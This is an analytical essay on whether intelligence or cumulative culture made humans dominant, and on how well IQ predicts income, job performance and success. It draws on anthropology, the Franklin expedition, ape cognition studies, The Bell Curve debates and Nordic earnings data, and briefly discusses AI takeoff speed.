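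Belief in innate differences doesn't commit anyone to eugenic or even conservative politics. Alexander drew egalitarian conclusions from it in *The Parable Of The Talents*, as did the Marxist writer Freddie deBoer in *The Cult of Smart* (2020), which argues that a society that rewards academic talent is unjust because nobody earns that talent. Young would have agreed with much of this. In 2001 he complained in the *Guardian* that Tony Blair was using "meritocracy" as a term of praise. Young thought it made good sense to give people jobs on merit, but he objected when people with one kind of merit hardened into a class that excluded everyone else.

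## Did intelligence make humans the dominant species?

The species claim is the easiest of the four to start testing, because hardly anyone denies that humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and have far more control over the world. Yudkowsky's "The Power of Intelligence" attributes that control to humans' greater intelligence. Many anthropologists instead think humans came to dominate because they learn from one another so well that techniques improve over many generations, until people depend on things that none of them could have invented alone. They call this process cumulative culture.

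Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees, but that nobody is smart enough to work out how to live wherever they find themselves. They disagree with Pinker and other psychologists, who think humans have a unique gift for this. They ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in Arctic Canada. The Inuit there burned seal fat in stone lamps because there were no trees, and speared seals through breathing holes in the ice. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows. These break easily when stretched, so they lashed a web of sinew to the side of the bow that stretches. A newcomer would have to work out all of this, and much more, before freezing or starving.

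### How knowledge builds up

Copying alone doesn't make a population better off. Suppose that working out how to find food brings a forager a benefit of 10 but takes effort equal to 2, for a net gain of 8. The first person to copy the answer gets the full 10 without the effort, so copying spreads. But soon people are copying other copiers, and some of what they learn is out of date or comes from somewhere else. Copying keeps spreading until copiers get the right answer only 80% of the time. They then gain 8 on average, the same as people who work out the answer themselves, so the group is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

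Boyd and colleagues conclude that culture helps a population only if it also improves what there is to copy. People can make such improvements by learning for themselves when the answer is easy to see and copying when it isn't, and by building on one another's work. Designing a good bow from scratch is hard, but about half of very small changes to a decent bow will improve it. A bowmaker's pupils can start from the improved bow, whereas an animal's improvements are lost when it dies.

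Finally, people can copy whoever is most successful without knowing the reason for the success. Someone whose uncle's bow shoots farther may copy its thickness, its taper and the plaiting of its sinew, although only the plaiting matters. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy even visibly pointless steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. The chimpanzees open the box more efficiently, but the children's habit is safer when nobody knows which steps matter. Women in Fiji avoid certain toxic fish during pregnancy, which protects them from poisoning, but they give other reasons for avoiding the fish.

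Small gains in copying accuracy can make a skill last much longer as it is passed from one learner to the next. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying the skill correctly, the first to get it wrong will on average be the tenth, or the twentieth if the chance is 95%. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post about how suddenly AI might improve, uses this arithmetic to suggest that culture could become much more useful to a species after only a slight improvement in its ability to copy.

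The size of the population may matter too. In 2004 Henrich published a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short by an amount α, but attempts vary by an amount β, and with more learners there is a better chance that somebody surpasses the original. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

β × (0.577 + ln N) − α

where ln is the natural logarithm. If α is seven times β, a population needs about 620 learners to keep the skill from declining. If the skill is harder to copy and α is nine times β, it needs about 4,500. A small, isolated population could therefore lose its most difficult skills without anyone becoming less intelligent.

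Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand inhabitants later had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians, and archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools that they no longer made. Dwight Read, an anthropologist, disputed Henrich's explanation, arguing that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for where they lived. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that evidence from archaeology and living peoples doesn't generally support a link between population size and complex technology. People also give up tools they no longer need, and the absence of bone points doesn't show whether people forgot how to make them or stopped wanting them.

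The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better example, because there is good evidence that they wanted what they had lost. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years afterwards they had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that filled their streams. They remembered that kayaks existed but couldn't make one. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 with all of these, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their shrinking population began to grow.

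### Lost explorers

In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage. He had a hand-picked crew, food for three years and an extensive library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men tried to escape on foot. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*. Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years, and the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the local Inuit to teach him to make skin clothes, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his expedition became the first to sail through the passage.

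The comparison is somewhat unfair to Franklin. Amundsen had a crew of only six, and land that feeds small groups of expert hunters may not feed more than a hundred men in one place, however skilled they are. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's men. But they had two years to work out how to live there, and they failed. Nobody supposes Franklin's men were less intelligent than the Inuit, so intelligence can't explain why one group starved where the other lived. The case is weaker evidence about the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because everyone involved had a human brain.

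### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested that difference. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a trick by watching. Children this young should do better than the apes at both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly at the social ones if humans have evolved a special gift for learning from others.

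| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The results fit the second prediction well. Nearly two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from learning by watching, the ability that the theory of cumulative culture depends on. But that part of the test had only three trials, and the demonstrator was a human, from whom an ape might learn less than a child does. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies using the social tasks, it made no significant difference whether apes interacted with humans or with their own species.

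The equal scores on physical tasks are harder to interpret. Subjects could guess many of the answers correctly, which raises low scores more than high ones, making species look more alike. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. Herrmann and colleagues think children later overtake apes at everything because they use their social skills to absorb what their culture knows. Someone who believes in general intelligence could reply that the children's brains are still maturing. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a test given at only one age.

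Herrmann and colleagues also mention a result that doesn't fit their theory neatly: children did better than apes at three of the four tasks about physical causes, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. They acknowledge that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would be closer to Pinker's view.

### The long wait

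The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that cleverer animals don't generally dominate less clever ones. Chimpanzees, for example, live alongside leopards, which sometimes eat them. It suggests that humans may have crossed a threshold no other animal has reached, and several commenters thought this was the ability to accumulate knowledge. One quoted the writer David Chapman, who argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He writes that powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution and not because people were born more intelligent.

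Our species is about 300,000 years old, and its brain reached roughly its present size long before people began farming about 12,000 years ago. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, observe that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that don't learn from one another. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, likewise says that the great leap in human understanding came gradually and late, and has sped up in recent centuries.

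Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. They had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, and only one other land mammal, a rodent, had made it there. They were living by the Arctic Ocean 15,000 years later, while chimpanzees did nothing similar. His argument is much stronger when he applies it to the Industrial Revolution. People born in 1900 had almost the same genes for brain development as people born in 1700, so innate intelligence can't explain why the later group had railways.

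Compounding knowledge would also produce a long delay. Suppose a population's stock of techniques doubles every 10,000 years. After 200,000 years the stock is about a million times larger, but half of the techniques were added in the last 10,000 years. Little would have changed for most of that time, even though the brains that made the growth possible were there from the start. The delay therefore shows that a human brain isn't enough to make a species powerful, though it may still be necessary.

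### What the brain contributes

Human history shows the effects of cultural change with little change in the brain. Testing what the brain contributes requires giving human culture to a different animal, which researchers have tried. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child. After years of training she could say about four words. Chimpanzees aren't built for speech, which made this a hard test, but chimpanzees that learned signs instead never joined in human culture as a child does. Boyd and colleagues accept that, despite earnest efforts, chimpanzees can't be raised to become humans.

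In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from one brain to another. An imaginary speaker in his paper says that they would probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. If so, asking whether the brain or culture took humans to the Moon is like asking whether a rectangle owes its area to its length or its width. Rockets are also a bad example of copying without understanding, because somebody had to do the calculations for the Moon landing, whereas a hunter can copy a bow without knowing why it works.

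If the human advantage is an ability to learn from others, that ability is also in the brain, and it counts as intelligence in Yudkowsky's broad sense. So the anthropologists have given good reasons to reject the narrow claim that humans prevailed because each of them was good at solving problems alone, but they haven't refuted the broader claim that intelligence made humans dominant. Only the narrow claim would support an analogy with a single brilliant machine.

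Yudkowsky makes a separate argument based on how the brain evolved. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, which could have gone to fighting disease, for example. Whenever a mutation made the brain more efficient, our ancestors could have done the same thinking with a smaller brain. Instead their brains grew. He infers that extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used, just as people may spend more on lighting when it gets cheaper.

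He also compares how long the changes took, using dates that put about 3.2 million years between the ape-like *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and us. If every improvement had been far harder than the last, the second stage should have taken much longer than the first. He admits that the fossils are arbitrary markers, and that natural selection probably favoured intelligence more strongly in the later stage. But human brains still look mostly like enlarged chimpanzee brains, so evolution can't have needed a completely new design.

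Evolution is also very inefficient at improving designs. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 500,000 this takes about 875 generations. Yudkowsky expects engineers to get from an ape-like mind to a human one more easily than evolution did, because they can plan ahead. He also sees no reason why progress should become harder just above the human level. His term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" refers to whether a machine could then use each gain to make the next one.

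This is good evidence against the idea that brains had reached a limit, but weaker evidence about the power of individual reasoning, because natural selection depends on surviving children, not inventions. Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann, whom many considered the cleverest person of his century, had only one child. Selection may have favored larger brains because there was more and more culture to learn. Boyd and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the brain's rapid growth over the last 500,000 years, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) explains the long human childhood in a similar way. Theories based on individual reasoning and on culture both predict growing brains, so the fossils can't distinguish between them.

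### Would the jump happen again?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees in a short time but doubts that AI will repeat this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's account of the dispute, presents him as the current champion of the gradualist view, which he took up in a 2018 essay called "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for a way of life in which being good at technology or at accumulating culture hardly mattered. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at technology, but selection would not have favored those changes until circumstances made them useful.

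If a breeder selected horses only for their looks for a century and then started breeding them for speed, the horses might become much faster within a few generations. A breeder who had always wanted speed would see no such jump. AI companies have wanted useful machines from the beginning, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, with weaker AI systems changing the world before the strongest arrive. That would give people more warning, but it wouldn't limit how capable the machines eventually became.

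*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* adds another reason for doubt. Before culture, animals passed on their genes but almost nothing they had learned. Human abilities rose sharply once each generation could start from what the last one had learned. AI developers don't discard what a system has learned after every small change to its design, so they don't have that enormous waste to eliminate.

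Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that it doesn't matter what evolution was aiming at. He argued that a fairly small change to an ape's brain brought a huge range of new abilities, from metalworking to nuclear physics, so such changes exist and engineers might come across one. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also gives reason to doubt that engineers will pursue every simple improvement in time. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. The post very roughly estimates a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that AI builders will continually pursue all simple, powerful changes. Christiano's argument needs both to be true, which has a 15% chance if they are independent, although the post describes the whole question as too uncertain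 for such numbers to carry much weight.

Christiano seems right that the speed of the human jump is poor evidence for how fast an AI jump would be. Yudkowsky's reply shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that it is likely.

### An AI that starts with the library

Franklin's men had only their own culture, which was the wrong one for the Arctic, whereas an AI trained on most of what people have written starts with much of the knowledge of many cultures. If humans became dominant mainly because of better individual minds, a machine with a better mind might still surpass people as far as people surpassed chimpanzees. If they became dominant mainly through accumulated knowledge, the machine has less of an advantage, because people have that knowledge too. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argued that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, so AI could accumulate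 it faster than humans but could never be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Vinding adds that science already lets people understand any future intelligence in physical and computational terms, whereas chimpanzees have no such understanding of people.

Yudkowsky considered this argument in 2013 and replied that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. They pass on skills slowly, by talking and demonstrating, and training an expert takes more than twenty years. An AI could copy a complete skill to thousands of other machines. He conceded that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. But printing seems to have brought enormous gains even though humans could already speak and write. I think this reply is strong, because if cheaper books could change the world so much, perfect copying of skills might change it at least as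 much.

In Henrich's formula, α is zero for machines that copy a skill exactly, so the skill never decays and even a tiny population can keep it. But β is also zero, because identical copies never surpass the original by luck. The machines would have to find improvements by trying new things and seeing which worked, and testing a new bow would still require shooting it. The cultural theory therefore makes a lone AI that starts with nothing look less dangerous than Yudkowsky's early essays suggest, and a large population of AIs that share everything they learn look more dangerous.

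Such a population would inherit only the culture that people have recorded. Franklin's men didn't learn to hunt seals from the library on their ships, and the Polar Inuit couldn't build kayaks again just from remembering them. An AI would have to learn unrecorded skills from the people who practise them, as Amundsen did, or work them out by experiment.

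## How well do test scores predict who succeeds?

The personal claim is about differences among people, so researchers have tested it since the early twentieth century by giving intelligence tests to thousands of young people and finding out years later what became of them. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, reprints his 2007 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 49 sets of data on intelligence and later success from earlier studies. He compared test scores with two other predictors, parents' social status and school grades.

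| Correlation with later | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test score | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Parents' social status | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| School grades | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Strenze's figures are corrected for errors in the tests and in what people report about themselves. When Strenze kept only studies that tested people before age 19 and measured their success after 29, the correlations of test scores with occupation and income rose to 0.45 and 0.23. In these studies, intelligence explains about 31% of the variance in education, 20% in occupation and 5% in income. Strenze concluded that intelligence is a powerful predictor of success, but not an overwhelmingly better one than parents' socioeconomic status or school grades.

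The correlation between test scores and income depends a good deal on age. It was almost zero among people aged 20 to 24, probably because many of the cleverest were still students, but 0.27 in the early thirties and 0.31 in the late thirties. This may help to explain why *Is IQ positively related to income?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a correlation of only 0.07 between IQ and personal income among 3,688 people. The correlation with household income was 0.15. The participants were online volunteers who reported their own incomes, so the result is weaker evidence than the long-term studies in Strenze's collection.

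Strenze also gathered other researchers' pooled results on success outside school and work. Intelligence correlated at 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, 0.10 with popularity in a group, 0.07 with success in negotiation (based on only five studies) and 0.05 with happiness. Yudkowsky counts charm and persuasion as part of intelligence, but tests of g seem to measure little of either.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means at the top

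In *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007), the economist Jay Zagorsky studied 7,403 Americans in their forties whom a government survey had followed since 1979. He found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, holding various other factors constant. So a person with an IQ of 130 would earn roughly $7,000 to $18,500 more a year than an otherwise similar person with an IQ of 100. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure that plots his data, shows a correlation of 0.30 between IQ and income without adjusting for other factors.

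Suppose IQ and income have that correlation, and both follow a bell curve once incomes are converted to ranks. How likely is someone with an IQ of 145 to reach the top 1% of earners?

1. An IQ of 145 is 3 standard deviations above average, so the best guess for this person's income is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, standard deviations above average.
2. Incomes among people with the same IQ still vary, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.09), or 0.954.
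3. The top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above average. That is 1.43 above the best guess, or 1.5 times the remaining spread.
4. On a bell curve, about 7% of people are at least that far above the middle.

A person with an IQ of 145 would have about a 7% chance of being among the top 1% of earners, which is about seven times the chance for the population as a whole. Rationalists can fairly cite that advantage, and critics can just as fairly cite the 93% of people with that IQ who would not get there. Very few people have an IQ of 145 or more, so in a city of a million adults they would make up only about 110 of the 10,000 top earners. The average IQ of the top earners would be about 112.

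I think the critic has the better case against the personal claim as usually worded, because a factor that leaves 91% of the variance unexplained can't account for most of the differences in people's incomes. But an investor who had to bet on a stranger's future and could ask for only one fact might still sensibly ask for a test score.

Test scores predict wealth less well than income. Zagorsky found no strong relationship between IQ and how much people owned. According to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), he pointed to university car parks, which are full of old, cheap cars belonging to very clever people. People with high scores did not reliably avoid financial trouble either. The share who had used up all the credit on a card fell from 12.1% at an IQ of 90 to 5.4% at 115, then rose to 6% above 125. In that top group, 11% sometimes missed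 payments.

Zagorsky couldn't tell from his data why higher incomes hadn't made people with high IQs wealthier, though he suspected that they saved less. He also compared people in similar circumstances. If those circumstances include anything a high score helps people get, such as a degree or a good salary, the comparison leaves out part of intelligence's effect on wealth.

### The fight over *The Bell Curve*

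Strenze explains that a correlation between test scores and success could arise in at least three ways. Intelligent people may be better at solving the problems they face in life and work. Or children of rich, educated parents may do better both on tests and in life, without one causing the other. Or colleges and employers may choose people by their scores, so that high scorers get the good places whether or not the scores measure anything useful. Strenze found only one published study that had tested this third explanation directly.

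*The Bell Curve* (1994), by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray, argued for the first explanation. They used the survey that Zagorsky later used, whose participants had taken a military aptitude test in 1980. For each outcome, such as being poor or dropping out of school, they fitted an equation that predicted a person's chances from the test score, an index of the parents' social status, and age. In their main analyses of white participants, the score was usually a stronger predictor than the parents' status. Someone with parents of average status and a score 2 standard deviations below average had a 26% chance of being poor, compared with 11% for someone with an average score and parents 2 standard deviations below average in status.

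Their book also made claims about race and genes, which caused most of the public anger. The critics relevant to whether test scores predict individual success reanalyzed the same data with a different equation.

In *Inequality by Design* (1996), Claude Fischer and five other sociologists at Berkeley reanalyzed the data behind *The Bell Curve*. They thought that book's index of parents' status was so crude that it made family background look unimportant. They corrected the index and added other features of a young person's surroundings, including the number of siblings, the region, the kind of school and whether both parents were at home. The effect of the test score on poverty shrank but did not disappear, and social surroundings taken together mattered at least as much. Fischer and his colleagues also objected that the test measured schooling, because participants had taken it at ages from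 about 15 to 23, when some had had many more years of school than others. A later analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob supports part of this objection. It estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points.

The economist James Heckman, who later won a Nobel Prize, and several colleagues also challenged the book, using data on wages. They let the effect of ability on wages vary by sex and race, and accounted for schooling, work experience, and mental abilities other than g. They confirmed that g accounts for most of what the different tests have in common. But the wage gain from g differed between groups, which it should not if employers reward ability alone. Measured ability explained only a modest part of the differences in wages, and its contribution was much smaller after they accounted for schooling and experience.

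That last step makes intelligence look less important than it may be. Suppose a high score gets a woman into medical school and she then earns a doctor's salary. If researchers compare her only with other doctors, her score will seem to have done little for her, although it got her the job. Researchers exaggerate the effect of intelligence when they control for too little family background, but if they also control for schooling, they hide one of the main ways intelligence could affect success.

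Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship (1995) dealt with family background more neatly by comparing siblings, who share their parents' money, education and neighbourhood whether or not anyone has measured these well. If the sibling with the higher score also does better, the parents' status can't be the reason. Korenman and Winship found that the effects of test scores among siblings were close to those in *The Bell Curve*, except possibly for outcomes among the participants' young children. So Herrnstein and Murray had not greatly exaggerated the effect of intelligence.

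Herrnstein and Murray had understated the effect of family, though. Their index of family background contained a lot of measurement error, which made that effect look weaker. It also left out things such as growing up with a single parent. After allowing for these problems, Korenman and Winship concluded that family background was at least as important as IQ, and perhaps more important.

Sibling studies are the best of this evidence, and *More than general intelligence* cites Korenman and Winship's as one of several that suggest intelligence has a causal effect. Such studies can't rule out other differences between siblings, such as health or a parent's favouritism, but they make it hard to maintain that test scores merely reflect parents' wealth. Strenze's results point the same way, because parents' status didn't predict success better than test scores did, as it should have if it explained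 the whole link between scores and success.

Herrnstein and Murray had also argued that intelligence was becoming more important during the twentieth century, and that this was dividing society into classes by IQ. Strenze looked for this growing importance in results from 1929 to 2003 and found no consistent trend.

### Character and other skills

Success may depend on traits that intelligence tests don't measure, which economists call noncognitive skills. In Strenze's collection, conscientiousness and extraversion correlate only weakly with income, at 0.07 and 0.10. But most such studies rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and lazy people may not report that they are lazy.

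Erik Lindqvist and Roine Vestman (2011) compared Swedish men's earnings with their earlier assessments for conscription. The army had tested the men's intelligence, and a psychologist had interviewed each of them to judge how well he would cope with military service, looking for qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Men who ended up unemployed or very badly paid tended to lack these noncognitive skills rather than cognitive ones. Among skilled workers and men who earned more than the median, intelligence was the better predictor of pay.

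That pattern makes sense if employers first need people to turn up and get along with others. Someone who can't do this may lose job after job, however clever they are. But critics can draw only limited support from the study, because intelligence was the stronger predictor of high achievement, which is where rationalists claim it matters most.

In *What grades and achievement tests measure* (2016), Lex Borghans and colleagues, including Heckman, used several datasets from different countries and found that grades and achievement tests predict important life outcomes substantially better than IQ does. They explained this by showing that grades and achievement tests also reflect personality, which was generally a better predictor than IQ.

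This casts doubt on part of the evidence in *The Bell Curve*, whose military test was closer to an achievement test than to a pure measure of reasoning. If persistent pupils learn more mathematics and so score higher, some of the benefit that Herrnstein and Murray attributed to intelligence is due to persistence. The finding about personality is less secure. Chen Zisman and Yoav Ganzach replied in 2022 with an analysis of several large surveys, in which intelligence predicted education, grades and pay better than personality did. Strenze's figures also raise a problem for Borghans, because school grades hardly predicted income.

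Narrower mental abilities also have some influence on which occupations people end up in. *More than general intelligence* reports that occupations differ most in general intelligence (g), but also a lot in particular abilities. For example, mechanics and engineers score high on technical ability, while lawyers and religious workers score low. Among men, the differences between occupations in technical ability were about 80% as large as the differences in g.

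### Who does the job well?

For years the standard estimate of how well intelligence tests predict job performance was a correlation of 0.51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in a 1998 paper that has been cited more than 6,500 times. In 2022 Paul Sackett and his colleagues reduced the estimate to 0.31, which lowers the share of variance in job performance explained by test scores from 26% to about 10%.

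The two sides disagree mainly about a statistical correction. A company that hires only the top-scoring half of its applicants can't measure how the other half would have performed. The people it hires have a narrower range of scores, which makes the correlation between scores and performance weaker than it would be among all the applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction and correct for it by raising the observed correlation.

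How much researchers should raise the observed correlation between test scores and job performance depends on how the company chose its staff, as Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. If it hired the top-scoring half of applicants, the spread of scores among staff is only 60% of that among applicants, and the correlation should be raised by about 67%. If it chose people by interview, and interview ratings correlate with test scores at 0.5 or less, the spread hardly shrinks and the correction should usually be under 10%. An observed correlation of 0.20 would become 0.33 in the first case and at most about 0.22 in the second.

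In about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people who already worked for the company. Sackett and colleagues argue that employers had almost never chosen these people by the test in question, so the small correction was right. Earlier reviewers had taken the large correction from the other 20% and applied it to all the studies. Sackett and colleagues admit that they had made and taught the same mistake. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recall a journal reviewer who wished they had pointed it out 40 years earlier. In their revised ranking, structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same planned questions, rank first, with a correlation of 0.42.

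Defenders of the old figure replied quickly. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, point out that 88% of the studies behind the new estimate used a single US Employment Service test. The test's manual lists the spread of scores for each group of workers, and Hunter had found that the spread was typically about two-thirds of that in the working population. They think this calls for a large correction, whatever narrowed the range. People may have left jobs they found too hard or been promoted out of jobs they found too easy. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, add that companies quite often hire 30% or fewer of their applicants, which narrows the range further. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett's group answers that it doesn't object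 to corrections when the necessary information exists, but that many of the original studies lack information on how the employees had been chosen.

Part of the quarrel seems to be about which people to compare. An employer filling an accounting job wants to know how well a test predicts performance among applicants. Steel and Fariborzi found in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity* (2024) that using the national spread of scores, instead of the spread among recent applicants, makes the test look more predictive than it is. But someone who asks how much intelligence matters in life may want to know how adults picked at random would do as accountants. Many would fail, and the correlation between scores and performance would be higher. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that in any case applicants' scores vary only about 10% less than the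 population's.

The corrections can be very large. For professional and managerial jobs, Ones and Viswesvaran prefer an estimate of 0.74, although the observed correlation was 0.32. For unskilled jobs, the corrected estimate is 0.39 and the observed correlation is 0.13. A correlation of 0.74 would support the defenders' view, at least for complex work, because it would mean that intelligence explains 55% of the variance in how well people do it. However, more than half of the 0.74 comes from the corrections, so I would not rest the personal claim on it. The rise from simple jobs to complex ones is better supported, since it also appears in the uncorrected figures.

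Performance is also hard to measure. Most studies use supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor may reward a pleasant manner. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a large US Army project in which intelligence correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with tests of how well soldiers could do their work. Both figures are corrected for range restriction. They are good evidence that intelligence helps people do a job, and perhaps better evidence that ratings don't always reflect how well people do it.

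Newer studies give lower figures still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people, and reports a correlation of 0.22 after corrections and 0.16 before. Sackett and colleagues suggest the drop is because there are fewer manufacturing jobs now and work depends more on dealing with people. Ones and Viswesvaran think modern jobs ought to demand more intelligence, and suspect that recent journals favoured studies with surprising results or new kinds of test. The debate was still going on in September 2025, when six of the critics published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues).

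### Does it stop mattering at the top?

The calculation about the person with an IQ of 145 assumed that the link between intelligence and income is the same at the extremes as in the middle. Data from two Nordic countries conflict on whether this is true.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men in Sweden with their scores on military tests. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at 1 standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2% (Linköping University, 2023). The researchers had expected something like this, and they think that family background and cumulative advantage, in which early success brings the resources for more success, matter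 more than ability at the top.

In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis with 336,000 Finnish men. His results were almost the same as Sweden's for the bottom 90% of earners, but quite different above that. In Finland, scores kept rising with earnings, and rose faster towards the top. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings had an average score at about the 68th percentile, and men in the top 1% were at the 80th. The highest of nine score bands contained 29% of the top earners in Finland, whereas in Sweden the share in that band fell steeply among the top 3%.

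Terviö called the difference a mystery and considered several explanations:

- Rich people can often turn earnings into investment income, and the two countries may draw the line differently. But leaving out income from businesses made little difference to the Finnish results.
- Swedes took the test before military service and Finns in their first weeks of it. If many future high earners in Sweden couldn't be bothered to try, their scores would be too low. Terviö had no evidence that this happened.
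- The two economies may really reward ability differently at the top, though he couldn't think of a mechanism that would make them do so.

Terviö's data understate the highest Finnish wages, because the statistics office replaces the top 1% with a single typical figure. That should have flattened the curve, so it can't explain why the curve was steep. *Steeper at the Top*, a fuller 2024 study by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, found the same rising pattern in Norway. Sweden now looks like the exception, so its plateau is a weak basis for a general claim that intelligence stops mattering among the rich.

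On average, the top earners in the Finnish data outscored only four men in five, about what one would expect if intelligence and income had a correlation of 0.3. Terviö also found that noncognitive skills, which the Finnish army measures with 218 yes-or-no questions, rose with earnings in much the same way. The two kinds of score correlated at only 0.41, so they partly measured different things.

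These comparisons start from people's earnings and look back at their scores. Starting from the scores is a better way to test whether more intelligence keeps helping, and there the evidence against a ceiling is fairly strong. When Terviö did this, average earnings rose with scores all the way up, and somewhat faster near the top. Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) followed 48,558 people in four American and British studies to test the popular idea that extra IQ points are useless, or even harmful, beyond 100 or 120. They found no such threshold. On most measures of education, work, health and social life, people with higher scores did better all the way up, and allowing for a curved relationship typically explained only another 0.1% of the variance.

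Their data can't show much about the extremes, because only about 65 of 48,558 people would have an IQ above 145. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave twelve-year-olds the SAT, which could distinguish among children who would all have got nearly every question right on an ordinary test. Within the top 1%, those in the highest quarter went on to earn more doctorates, register more patents and publish more research than those in the lowest. Of 320 participants who had scored in the top one in 10,000, 44% had a doctorate, counting medical and law degrees, by about age 38.

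These results are hard to reconcile with Terman's finding that his most and least successful men differed only slightly in IQ. The discrepancy may come from the tests, since Terman's were much worse at telling very bright children apart. Using doctorates to measure success also somewhat exaggerates how well test scores predict it, because universities admit people partly on their scores on other tests. Patents are better evidence because patent examiners don't consider inventors' test scores.

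## How much do family, country and luck decide?

Test scores leave more than 90% of the variance in income unexplained, so researchers have looked for people of similar ability whose circumstances differ. People's beliefs about what causes success also affect their politics. *From Rumbold to Carnegie to TechBro* (DeLong, 2025) reproduces a passage describing surveys in which people who thought success depended on hard work tended to oppose redistribution, whether they were rich or poor. Those who credited inherited money or connections tended to support it.

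### What parents pass on

In the United States, parents' and children's incomes correlate at around 0.4. *Income and IQ* (Collins, 2011) cites research by Tom Hertz, who estimated that a son born into the richest tenth of families had a 22.9% chance of reaching the top tenth himself, compared with 1.3% for a son born into the poorest tenth.

The economists Bowles and Gintis (2002), in *The Inheritance of Inequality*, estimated how much of the correlation comes through each of five channels.

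| Channel | Part of the correlation in income |
|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.12 |
| Schooling | 0.07 |
| Race | 0.07 |
| IQ | 0.04 |
| Personality | 0.02 |

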